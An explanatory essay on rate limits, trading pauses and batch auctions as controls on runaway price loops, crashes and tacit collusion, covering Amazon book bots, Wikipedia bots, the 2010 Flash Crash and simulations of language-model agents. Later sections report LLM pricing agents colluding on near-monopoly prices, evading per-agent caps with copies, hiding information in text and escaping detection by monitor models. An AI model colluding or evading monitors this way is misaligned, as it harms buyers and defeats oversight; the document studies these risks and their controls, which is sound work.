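The loop takes about 52 rounds to raise a price from $100 to $23.7 million. At one round a second, that would be about 52 seconds, but these programs took a day for each round. If the loop began near $100, it had been running for about six weeks when Eisen's laboratory found it. It continued for ten more rounds, until bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23.

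This loop already ran as slowly as a strict rate limit would have made it run. The sellers had weeks to step in and didn't, because neither was paying attention and neither program had what Eisen calls a "sanity check". A $1,000 ceiling in either program would have stopped the rise by about the tenth round, whether each round took a day or a second.

Resetting the price didn't end the loop either. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, reported that the book was back up to $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reported a price of $976.98 the following Monday.

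A loop's outcome depends on its gain, the factor by which one full round multiplies a change in price. The change grows if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The two pill sellers who each charged €0.40 plus half the rival's price had a gain of 0.25, so their prices settled at €0.80. Running their programs less often changes neither the gain nor the prices they settle at.

A rate limit slows the growth considerably. Over ten days, the book's price rises almost elevenfold at one round a day, but only a little more than triples at one round every two days. A limit on how far a price may move is even more reliable. If neither seller could raise its price by more than 5% a week, a tenfold increase would take at least 47 weeks.

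### Wikipedia's bots

Some loops continue for years without growing. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied the bots that maintain Wikipedia, using every edit to 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. The study counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the ten years. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years, typically with a month between reverts.

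These bots undid each other's work despite a rate limit. Wikipedia usually required them to wait 10 seconds between edits, or 5 if they were fighting vandalism. A bot editing every 10 seconds can make about 260,000 edits in a month, so the limit may have delayed the replies of bots that worked through long lists of articles.

Most of the disputed edits were to links between language editions, which had slightly different naming rules. Tsvetkova and colleagues believe the conflict ended in 2013, when many editions moved these links to Wikidata, a shared database. The move removed the source of the conflict, which a speed limit could not have done.

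Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubt that there was much conflict to end. They examined what the bots were doing and found that most reverts were routine maintenance, often even cooperation. Their main example is Addbot, which undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days in March 2013. Addbot was deleting old links that Wikidata had made redundant, a job Wikipedia's volunteers had approved beforehand, but a simple count of reverts would make it the biggest bot fight ever recorded.

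This clean-up followed from the actual solution, but a pause triggered by a surge in reverts would have halted it. A constant cap of one edit a minute would have stretched it from 20 days to more than 100.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash of 2010 combined a loop with a cascade. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures markets, published their findings that autumn. According to MarketWatch's summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), an investment fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m.

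The fund's program had a kind of rate limit. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of the same size, the fund also considered price and time, and the sale took more than five hours.

A limit tied to trading volume loosens when trading surges. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders passed more than 27,000 contracts among themselves but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under its 9% limit, the program could have sold about 2,400 more contracts over the next minute because of that trading alone, but fewer than 1,050 buy orders remained in the market. A fixed cap on contracts per minute would not have risen with volume.

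At 2:45:28 the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover, although the fund continued selling until about 2:51. The regulators' staff concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and trading programs time to reset.

Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, explained the pause to Congress (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). It begins when stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, would push the price beyond a threshold. For the E-Mini, the threshold was 6 index points. During the pause, the exchange matches no orders, but traders can cancel or change their orders and enter new ones at a stated price. Buyers can therefore return before anyone sells at a worse price.

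Duffy credits the five-second pause with helping to turn the market. But he also describes several firms absorbing the sales at 1,056 points and prices starting to rise from their low just before the pause, so it may only have coincided with the recovery. The price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, but one episode can't show whether the pause helped.

Pauses made matters worse in individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically after a sharp fall so that staff could check for faulty data or excessive risk. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but these firms supplied many of the buy orders, and when a large number of them withdrew at the same time, almost no buyers were left. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, some at a penny a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

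A pause also has to cover every place where people can trade. Duffy complained that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, orders went to other venues with even fewer buyers. The market-wide circuit breakers could have stopped trading everywhere, but at that time of day they required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, which had lost just under 10%. Regulators responded by introducing a five-minute pause across all US markets for any share in the scheme that moved 10% within five minutes.

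A five-second pause may also be too short after important news. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee raised this concern about future crashes, although they thought the pause had worked well in May 2010. People can barely read a headline in five seconds, though that is long enough for software to cancel an order.

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

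China introduced a market-wide trading pause at the start of 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day (SHINE, *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, 2016).

On 4 January, the first halt began at 1:12 p.m., and the market closed for the day at 1:33 after about six more minutes of trading. On 7 January, the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m., and the market closed at around 10. The regulator suspended the mechanism that night.

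Analysts blamed investors' rush to sell before a halt locked them in, according to Sharecast's *China suspends stock circuit breaker rule*. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. Suppose an investor would normally wait, expecting the price to recover by 0.5% later in the day. If the market closes first, the investor is stuck overnight and expects to lose a further 3%. Waiting is worth

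0.5 × (1 − q) − 3 × q

percent, where q is the chance that the market closes. Once q exceeds one in seven, selling immediately is better. Each such sale pushes the price closer to the threshold and raises q for everyone else, so the safety control creates a runaway loop of its own.

China's design made this more likely. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to close the market. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said the thresholds were too low and too close together. IHS Global Insight estimated in Jamaica Gleaner's *World could face months of Chinese market aftershocks* (2016) that the same thresholds would have stopped trading 20 times in the last quarter of 2015, or about once every three trading days.

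It is less clear whether the mechanism caused the falls. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that the Chinese regulator thought the mechanism had amplified the market's swings. But the regulator's spokesman, quoted by Fortune, denied that it was the main reason for the slump, and later analysis of intraday trading has disputed the magnet effect. Shanghai shares rose by almost 2% on the first day without the mechanism, but one day is too short a period to prove anything.

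The five-second pause in the E-Mini gave traders much less reason to rush, because they risked little by being unable to sell for five seconds and knew the market would reopen. Its trigger also depended on stop orders waiting in the system, so it was harder to predict than a trigger set at a round number on a public index.

### Batch auctions

While the E-Mini was paused, orders accumulated, and trading then restarted from a single price. Batch auctions handle all trading this way. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, finds the price at which the most shares can change hands, and completes all the trades at that price. Agents can send as many orders as they like, but none are filled until the interval ends.

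The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed running stock markets this way in 2015, with auctions a fraction of a second apart, mainly to curb the race for speed. In continuous trading, whoever reacts to news a thousandth of a second sooner can buy from a slower trader at an outdated price. In a batch, both traders' orders arrive in the same interval and compete on price, so a tiny speed advantage is worth very little.

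Batches can also soften a crash if buyers are slower than sellers. Suppose buyers want 10 shares at each whole-dollar price from $100 down to $91. In continuous trading, a sudden sale of 100 shares fills all their orders and takes the price down to $91. If the exchange waits a minute and two more groups of buyers arrive with the same orders, there are bids for 30 shares at each price, and the 100 shares sell at $97. But if the wait also brings in another 200 shares from frightened sellers, the price still falls to $91.

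Batching orders into periodic auctions helps only if the wait between auctions attracts proportionately more buying than selling. It doesn't remove a loop in which agents sell because the price has fallen. These agents see the result of one auction and send their orders to the next, so the loop advances one round per auction, and they all act on the same price at the same time.

Batch auctions are workable in practice. Many stock exchanges open and close the day with one, and Taiwan's exchange matched orders in batches throughout the day until March 2020, most recently every few seconds. This doesn't show that batching prevents crashes. The E-Mini pause is closer to a test, but it was a single auction during an emergency, and it is uncertain what turned the market.

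### Four hundred trading agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested several controls on simulated agents that trade as language models do. They first showed three models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) a series of market situations and asked each whether to buy, sell or hold. Each model held 300 shares, and some situations included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation.

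With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case and Luna sold in 77%. When they sold, they almost always sold everything. Without the headline, Luna didn't trade at all, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini often bought when the price dropped.

Wang and Saxena then built a market for one share worth $100 and filled it with agents that followed these measured choices. The agents acted at staggered times, each deciding once every four minutes because one widely used trading system takes about that long to reach a decision. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. A run lasted one simulated hour, and a fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash.

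One of three shocks began ten minutes into the hour: the fake headline, a ten-minute sale of 120,000 shares, or a faster sale of 220,000 shares that resembled the 2010 crash. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| | Fake headline | Ten-minute sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
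| Existing US exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits on losses and positions | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The automatic freeze blocks agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, without waiting for a language model to respond. It was the only single control that worked well against all three shocks. Requiring a second source stopped the headline crash completely but had no effect when agents reacted to prices.

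Hard limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. They prevented the agents from deepening the 2010-sized crash, but 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold before any of them had lost money. When Wang and Saxena had agents sell at a 3% loss instead of stopping, the price collapsed by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits.

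A trading pause can miss a crash that is slightly slower than the one its designers planned for. The pause that US exchanges already use never started after the fake headline in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. It compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

Wang and Saxena also varied how often the agents decided, which comes close to testing a rate limit directly. These results are again for 400 DeepSeek agents:

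| Time between an agent's decisions | Headline runs that crashed | Fall in ten-minute sale | Fall in 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 100% | 24.2% | 35.9% |
| 120 seconds | 100% | 13.6% | 24.6% |
| 240 seconds | 100% | 6.6% | 17.3% |

When agents were reacting to prices, slower ones did much less damage. Without agents, the 2010-sized crash took the price down by 9.2%. Agents making one decision a minute added about 27 percentage points to that fall. Agents making one every four minutes, the slowest pace, added about 8, which nearly doubled it. Each doubling of the interval between decisions removed a little under half of the added fall, because other traders had more time to buy before the agents checked the price again.

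Slowing the agents did not change how often the headline caused a crash, since each agent needed only one decision to sell everything. Spreading out their sales made crashes less frequent. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares in total, and the market fell 2.6% when that many shares were sold over ten minutes. When the agents had different decision intervals, from one to ten minutes, only 13% of the headline runs crashed, but with 600 such agents, 97% did. A limit on each agent can therefore prevent a cascade if it staggers their moves, until enough new agents join to cancel the benefit. Resetting every agent's limit at the same time would also cancel it, because the agents would all sell at once again.

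The freeze also interrupts trading when the market is calm. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because their own trades can move the price sharply. At ten minutes per freeze, that is about 6 and 24 minutes of lost trading an hour. A less sensitive trigger reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. Combined with hard limits, it still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the result without agents.

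The simulation probably makes the freeze look more effective than it would be in a real market. The models based their decisions on prices, their own position and the news, and didn't know about the freeze, so they had no reason to rush to trade before it, as investors may have done in China. The traders who buy below $100 also never withdraw, whereas many of the firms that normally bought shares did in 2010. A useful next test would be to tell the models about the freeze and let the buyers withdraw.

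### Choosing between a constant limit and a pause

A constant limit suits harm that builds up over many rounds, provided that someone checks often enough to interrupt it. If each round multiplies a price by g, the owner checks every T days, and the price may grow by a factor of at most M between checks, rounds need to be at least

T × ln(g) / ln(M)

days apart. For the fly book, with a weekly check and a tolerance of twice the proper price, that is one round every 2.4 days. If each round added only 5%, two a day would be acceptable. A seller can't calculate this in advance without knowing its rival's formula, so a price ceiling is easier to set and doesn't slow down ordinary price changes. Where no ceiling is obvious, or the harm isn't a price, a constant limit is a reasonable substitute.

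A pause is better when harm arrives faster than anyone can check and has a clear early sign, such as a sudden fall in price. That sign must be rare in normal activity, or the pause will keep interrupting useful work. The pause also has to apply across all venues where agents can trade, and stop sellers without driving away buyers. It should be short enough that agents lose little by waiting and have no reason to rush to act before it starts.

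Neither a rate limit nor a pause fits when a single action by each agent is enough to cause harm and the agents act at nearly the same time. A cap on the size of each order or a second source for the news addresses that problem more directly. Rate limits and pauses also don't resolve conflicts between programs with incompatible instructions, such as the bots that maintained Wikipedia's language links. Tacit collusion doesn't produce a sudden movement that would trigger a pause.

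## How far the evidence carries over to AI agents

Agents built on language models can settle on high prices within a few dozen decisions without being told to collude. In one set of experiments, making them decide fifty times less often hardly changed the outcome. Most differences between AI agents and petrol stations also make a simple cap less effective, because companies can copy agents and a single permitted action can have a large effect.

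### Collusion among language models

Research in this area follows an experiment that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran with GPT-4. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Two agents sell similar products for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent sets a price, then sees both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents cannot exchange messages. Each unit costs the seller $1, the competitive price is about $1.47 and a monopolist would charge about $1.93.

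Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two prompts, both of which told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first added a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the second added a reminder that lower prices usually sell more. Average prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, and much higher with the first. When Garra repeated the experiment, 76% of markets ended above the competitive price with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

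When Fish and colleagues replaced the notes the agents kept with text about avoiding a price war, the agents charged more. But the agents retaliated only mildly against price cuts. With the first prompt, when one GPT-4 agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its price by about 1 cent in the next round. Expecting a price war may therefore do more to keep prices high than actual punishment does, and a rate limit that delays punishment would not necessarily change that expectation.

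*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al., 2026) tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, in the same kind of market. Each of the 20 markets ran for 300 rounds and started near the competitive price. The average price was $1.67, a little under halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

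In another type of market, sellers choose quantities and the total determines the price. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, gave two sellers two products, so they could collude by each leaving one product to the other seller. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the others. Without controls, 45 of 90 runs ended in severe collusion, defined by how far the sellers had divided the products between them. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, so using different models is not a reliable remedy.

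High prices are hardest to sustain when products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that Gemini 3 Flash agents sustained them anyway. The agents saw every past price and set a new one each round, and customers kept only 15% of the gains from trade. In another set-up, the same model decided every 25 or 50 rounds, and customers kept 95%. This is weaker evidence for rate limits than it looks, because the slower agents also saw only summaries of their own results and none of their rival's prices.

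### Deciding fifty times less often

Bichler and colleagues separated these factors in the market that Fish and colleagues used. They ran each version five times, and each agent made 300 decisions. A score of 0 corresponds to the competitive price, and a score of 1 corresponds to the monopoly price. Scores slightly above 1 result from how the researchers set the scale, not from prices above the monopoly level.

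| What the agents saw and chose | A decision every round | A decision every 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All recent prices; chose one price | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| All recent prices; chose odds for each of 21 prices | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Summary of own results only; chose odds for each of 21 prices | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Slower decisions lowered the score by at most 0.10. When the researchers instead hid the rival's price and summarised the history, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.31.

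The comparison has two flaws, but neither is likely to explain the high scores. The slower agents saw 250 rounds of history instead of 100, and their scores cover only the last 100 rounds, in which they made two decisions. The slower agents in the first two rows had made the same choice in each of their last 50 decisions, so measuring over more rounds would have given much the same scores. Agents that decided every round but saw only the last five rounds had as few past decisions to look at as the slower agents, and they scored 1.13. The bottom row is less certain because those agents were still changing their prices.

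A more important limitation is that the agents had no reason to prefer early profit to late profit, so they lost nothing by waiting 50 rounds for a rival's response. The result fits the earlier calculation for sellers who expect to compete for years, but the experiment didn't test short relationships. Both agents also decided in the same rounds, so the experiment can't show the effect of staggered decisions. Wang and Saxena also varied decision frequency, but they measured crashes.

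A limit may still delay collusion. In one run with identical products, two language-model agents took about 45 rounds to reach the highest price, and four agents took 74 in another run. At one decision a day, that would be six to eleven weeks. The simple learning programs that Conjeaud and colleagues simulated need far more practice. They made about a million updates, which would take some 2,700 years at the same pace. A daily limit could therefore stop such programs from learning to collude in a live market, unless their owners trained them elsewhere first.

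### Copies and caps

A seller could get around a cap on each AI agent by running more copies of the agent. Germany's noon rule for petrol prices avoids this problem because it applies to the station, so a company can't get a second price increase by installing a second copy of its pricing software. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that developers can copy or restart an agent at almost no cost. If a seller runs 24 copies that take turns, and each may change the price once a day, the price can change every hour, and the reaction lag falls from a day to an hour. This weakens the case for a cap per agent, whatever harm it is meant to prevent.

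A cap on the total closes that gap but can block competition. Suppose a marketplace accepts only the first 1,000 price changes each hour. A large seller's agents could use up the quota with trivial changes, and a smaller rival would have to wait until the next hour to undercut that seller. For prices, a limit on each product listing, with a check on who owns the listing, is closer to the fuel rules. A total cap is better suited to a shared resource, as in the throttling that Reid and colleagues propose.

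On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the cap a stopgap in response to AI. According to its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152.

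One month of data is weak evidence about the cap's effect. Submissions that double in two years grow by about 3% a month, so the trend alone would have taken October's total to about 41,500. The actual total was 1.5% higher than that, but the academic calendar could explain the difference, and the total might have been higher still without the cap. The cap could also have restrained the heaviest users while more people submitted one or two papers each. To measure its effect, researchers would need several months of data on how many papers each person submitted before and after the change.

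### More in each permitted action

When a petrol station uses its one permitted increase, it sets one price for each fuel. An AI agent's permitted action could be an order for a thousand items, or an instruction that keeps working. An agent that may post one offer a day could promise to match any rival's price automatically. It would then respond to every price cut immediately without using another action, so the cap would not lengthen the reaction lag.

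This can happen even if nobody is trying to evade a limit. To save money on model calls, Bichler and colleagues had some agents set the probability of each possible price only once every 25 rounds, while ordinary software drew a new price from those probabilities every round. A limit on the model's decisions would have allowed 25 prices per decision. A limit creates a real delay only if it applies to the price that customers see.

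If an operator caps only the number of actions, the potential damage per hour also rises as its agents become more capable, because each action can do more harm. Reid and colleagues point to rapid growth since late 2024 in the length of software tasks that agents can complete alone.

### Messages outside the capped channel

Perth's petrol retailers took more than three years to settle on a shared schedule, partly because they seem to have signalled only through their prices. AI agents that can exchange messages might do it in one conversation, which a limit on price changes would not affect. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, chat mattered far more than timing. Agents' ability to exchange messages favours the critics of rate limits, because a hold rule could make it easier for agents to check that everyone is keeping to an agreed price.

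Idowu and colleagues cite research in which language models hid information in ordinary text, so a ban on messages about prices would be hard to enforce. Unlike an explicit agreement, which is illegal and may leave evidence, tacit collusion is mostly legal and leaves little evidence.

An agent's written reasoning can be a poor guide for investigators looking for collusion. Riemer and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of the DeepSeek model so that its profits ranged from almost competitive to highly collusive. They then asked a model to read the reasoning and estimate the probability that the agent was colluding. The average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% across that range. They repeated the test with a panel of seven models, and none detected the change.

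### Short dealings and first offers

Rate limits work better when agents deal with each other only briefly. In the earlier calculation, two agents that expect to compete for an hour can't sustain collusion if each has to wait more than about 34 minutes to respond. Patience also matters in experiments with language models. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that pairs of patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, while differences between agents generally weakened collusion. A difference in model size could instead strengthen it, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price.

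However, an agent can be short-lived while the companies using it compete for years. In the GPT-4 experiment, the model had no memory between rounds and relied on notes "written by a previous copy of yourself". Two retailers could replace their agents every hour and still collude for years if the notes or price records carried over. To judge whether a delay is long enough, a regulator should look at how long the companies expect to compete.

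In short dealings, the buyer may also be an agent that accepts an offer before better ones arrive, a problem that petrol stations don't have. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Sellers in such a market have more reason to answer quickly than to offer a low price.

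If the marketplace capped each seller's replies, the fastest reply would still win. The marketplace could instead collect offers for a minute and show them to the buyer's agent together, in random order. This borrows the idea of a batch auction, and it is a reason to set a common deadline rather than to limit the number of actions.

### How each limit fits each harm

The table summarizes the evidence on the three harms and the five forms of limit, with the strength of the evidence rated in brackets. "Strong" means that simple arithmetic supports the conclusion or that several kinds of evidence agree. "Moderate" means that there is field or experimental evidence, but with important gaps. "Weak" means that the evidence conflicts or consists mainly of reasoning.

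| Form of limit | Tacit collusion | Runaway loop | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on actions | Little effect between long-term rivals; may help in very short dealings (moderate) | Slows the growth but doesn't stop it (strong) | No effect if one action by each agent is enough (moderate) |
| Hold rule | May hinder coordination at first and stabilise it later (moderate) | Slows the growth (strong) | Delays reactions but may bunch them together (weak) |
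| One-sided limit on increases | May raise margins, but studies disagree (weak) | Slows rising prices but not falling ones (strong) | No effect on a rush to sell or switch (weak) |
| Common reset time | Removes speed advantages but can help agents coordinate (moderate) | Allows one round per reset (strong) | Makes the rush worse (moderate) |
| Pause | No effect, because no sudden movement triggers it (weak) | Gives people time to fix the cause (moderate) | Helps if it is short, but agents may rush to act before it starts (moderate) |

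These ratings assume that owners can't get around the limit with extra copies or automatic instructions. They also draw on evidence from all kinds of agents, including people. The evidence on collusion among language models comes entirely from simulations, mostly with small or inexpensive models.

### Other ways to discourage collusion

Telling agents not to collude is the easiest alternative, but its effects are the least predictable. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, it brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, barely above cost. In *Institutional AI*, a written ban reduced the share of runs with severe collusion only from 50% to 44%. Riemer and colleagues found that a similar instruction raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90 with the small DeepSeek model. But profits fell, which suggests that the instruction mainly confused the model. GPT-5.4 responded better to such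 prompts.

Fines can work if they are large enough. If collusion earns a seller an extra 100 a round and an authority detects it in one round out of five, each fine has to be at least 500 to cancel the expected gain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set fines at 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with warnings first and suspension as a last resort, and severe collusion fell to 5.6% of 90 runs. Riemer and colleagues let another copy of the model set the fines, which came to a few percent of profits, and the average price hardly changed. Garra used a penalty that grew with the accumulated overcharge. In seven runs with the profit-focused prompt, this penalty cut the collusion score from 0.57 to 0.08, while a warning about monitoring cut it only to 0.24.

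Both successful schemes had advantages that a real authority would lack. Garra's penalty used the exact competitive price, which nobody knows in a real market. *Institutional AI* used some of the same measures of market division to trigger fines and to score collusion, so some of the improvement may come from agents that avoided the measured signs but limited competition in other ways.

Adding a competitor had the largest effect in Garra's experiment. When a third seller set random prices around the old competitive level, the other two sellers' average price fell from $1.73 to $1.33. But more sellers don't always help. In the single run by Bichler and colleagues, all four agents ended at the highest price. The random seller may have lowered prices because it never followed the others.

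Restricting data did more than slowing decisions in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, but the restriction may have to cover every seller. In one run, only one of two agents could see its rival's price. That agent kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales that it could charge more. Prices moved in cycles well above the competitive level.

Riemer and colleagues want agents to pass behavioural tests before they may make market decisions. Testing the model alone would not be enough, because Gemini 3 Flash produced near-monopoly prices in some set-ups and near-competitive prices in others. Idowu and colleagues suggest a leniency policy that gives immunity to the first agent that reports a collusive pattern. This seems better suited to secret agreements, since a tacitly colluding agent may have little to report beyond prices that everyone can see.

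Rate limits are easier to check than most of these measures, but the agents in Bichler and colleagues' slower markets would have passed such a check while charging the monopoly price.

### A trial that could decide the matter

Researchers could run simulated markets that vary how often agents may change their prices, whether they do so together or at staggered times, and whether they see rivals' current prices, only delayed averages, or only their own sales, with random changes in demand. Testing three frequencies would make 18 combinations. All of them should be tested because, in theory, slower moves have little effect when sellers see everything but can help them collude when the data are noisy.

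A test of short relationships should end each market at random, after 100 simulated hours on average. Agents could change their prices every 1, 10 or 150 hours. The longest interval has to exceed the market's expected life because, with staggered timing, a rival can respond after half an interval. Most markets with the 150-hour interval would end before any agent could make a second move, so agents should keep their notes and move on to a new rival, as the students did in the Santa Cruz experiment.

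Riemer and colleagues' results imply that scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs, on a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit. With 30 runs of each combination, a comparison between two frequencies would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. If every run had four agents making 300 decisions each, the trial would cost roughly $1,300 at the prices Garra paid. Stronger models would cost more, but the trial should include some, since companies may prefer them for pricing.

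Researchers should compare the frequencies both after the same number of decisions and after the same amount of simulated time. Bichler and colleagues used the same number of decisions, so their slower markets ran for 50 times as many rounds. By that measure, a limit that delays high prices by ten weeks looks useless, even though buyers would save money during those weeks.

If rate limits work, prices should fall as the interval grows, whatever the agents can see. If they backfire, prices should rise with the interval, at least when agents move at the same time or have noisy data. If frequency is the wrong thing to regulate, information and timing should affect prices at every interval, and the length of the interval should make little difference. Further runs could let agents exchange messages or let each seller run several copies of its agent, to test whether a limit that works in the basic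 trial still works when agents can get around it.

An online marketplace could then repeat the most promising combinations with real sales. It would randomly assign intervals to whole product categories, so that competing sellers face the same rule, and run the experiment for at least a year. Unlike the economists who study petrol prices, the marketplace would know what every buyer paid.
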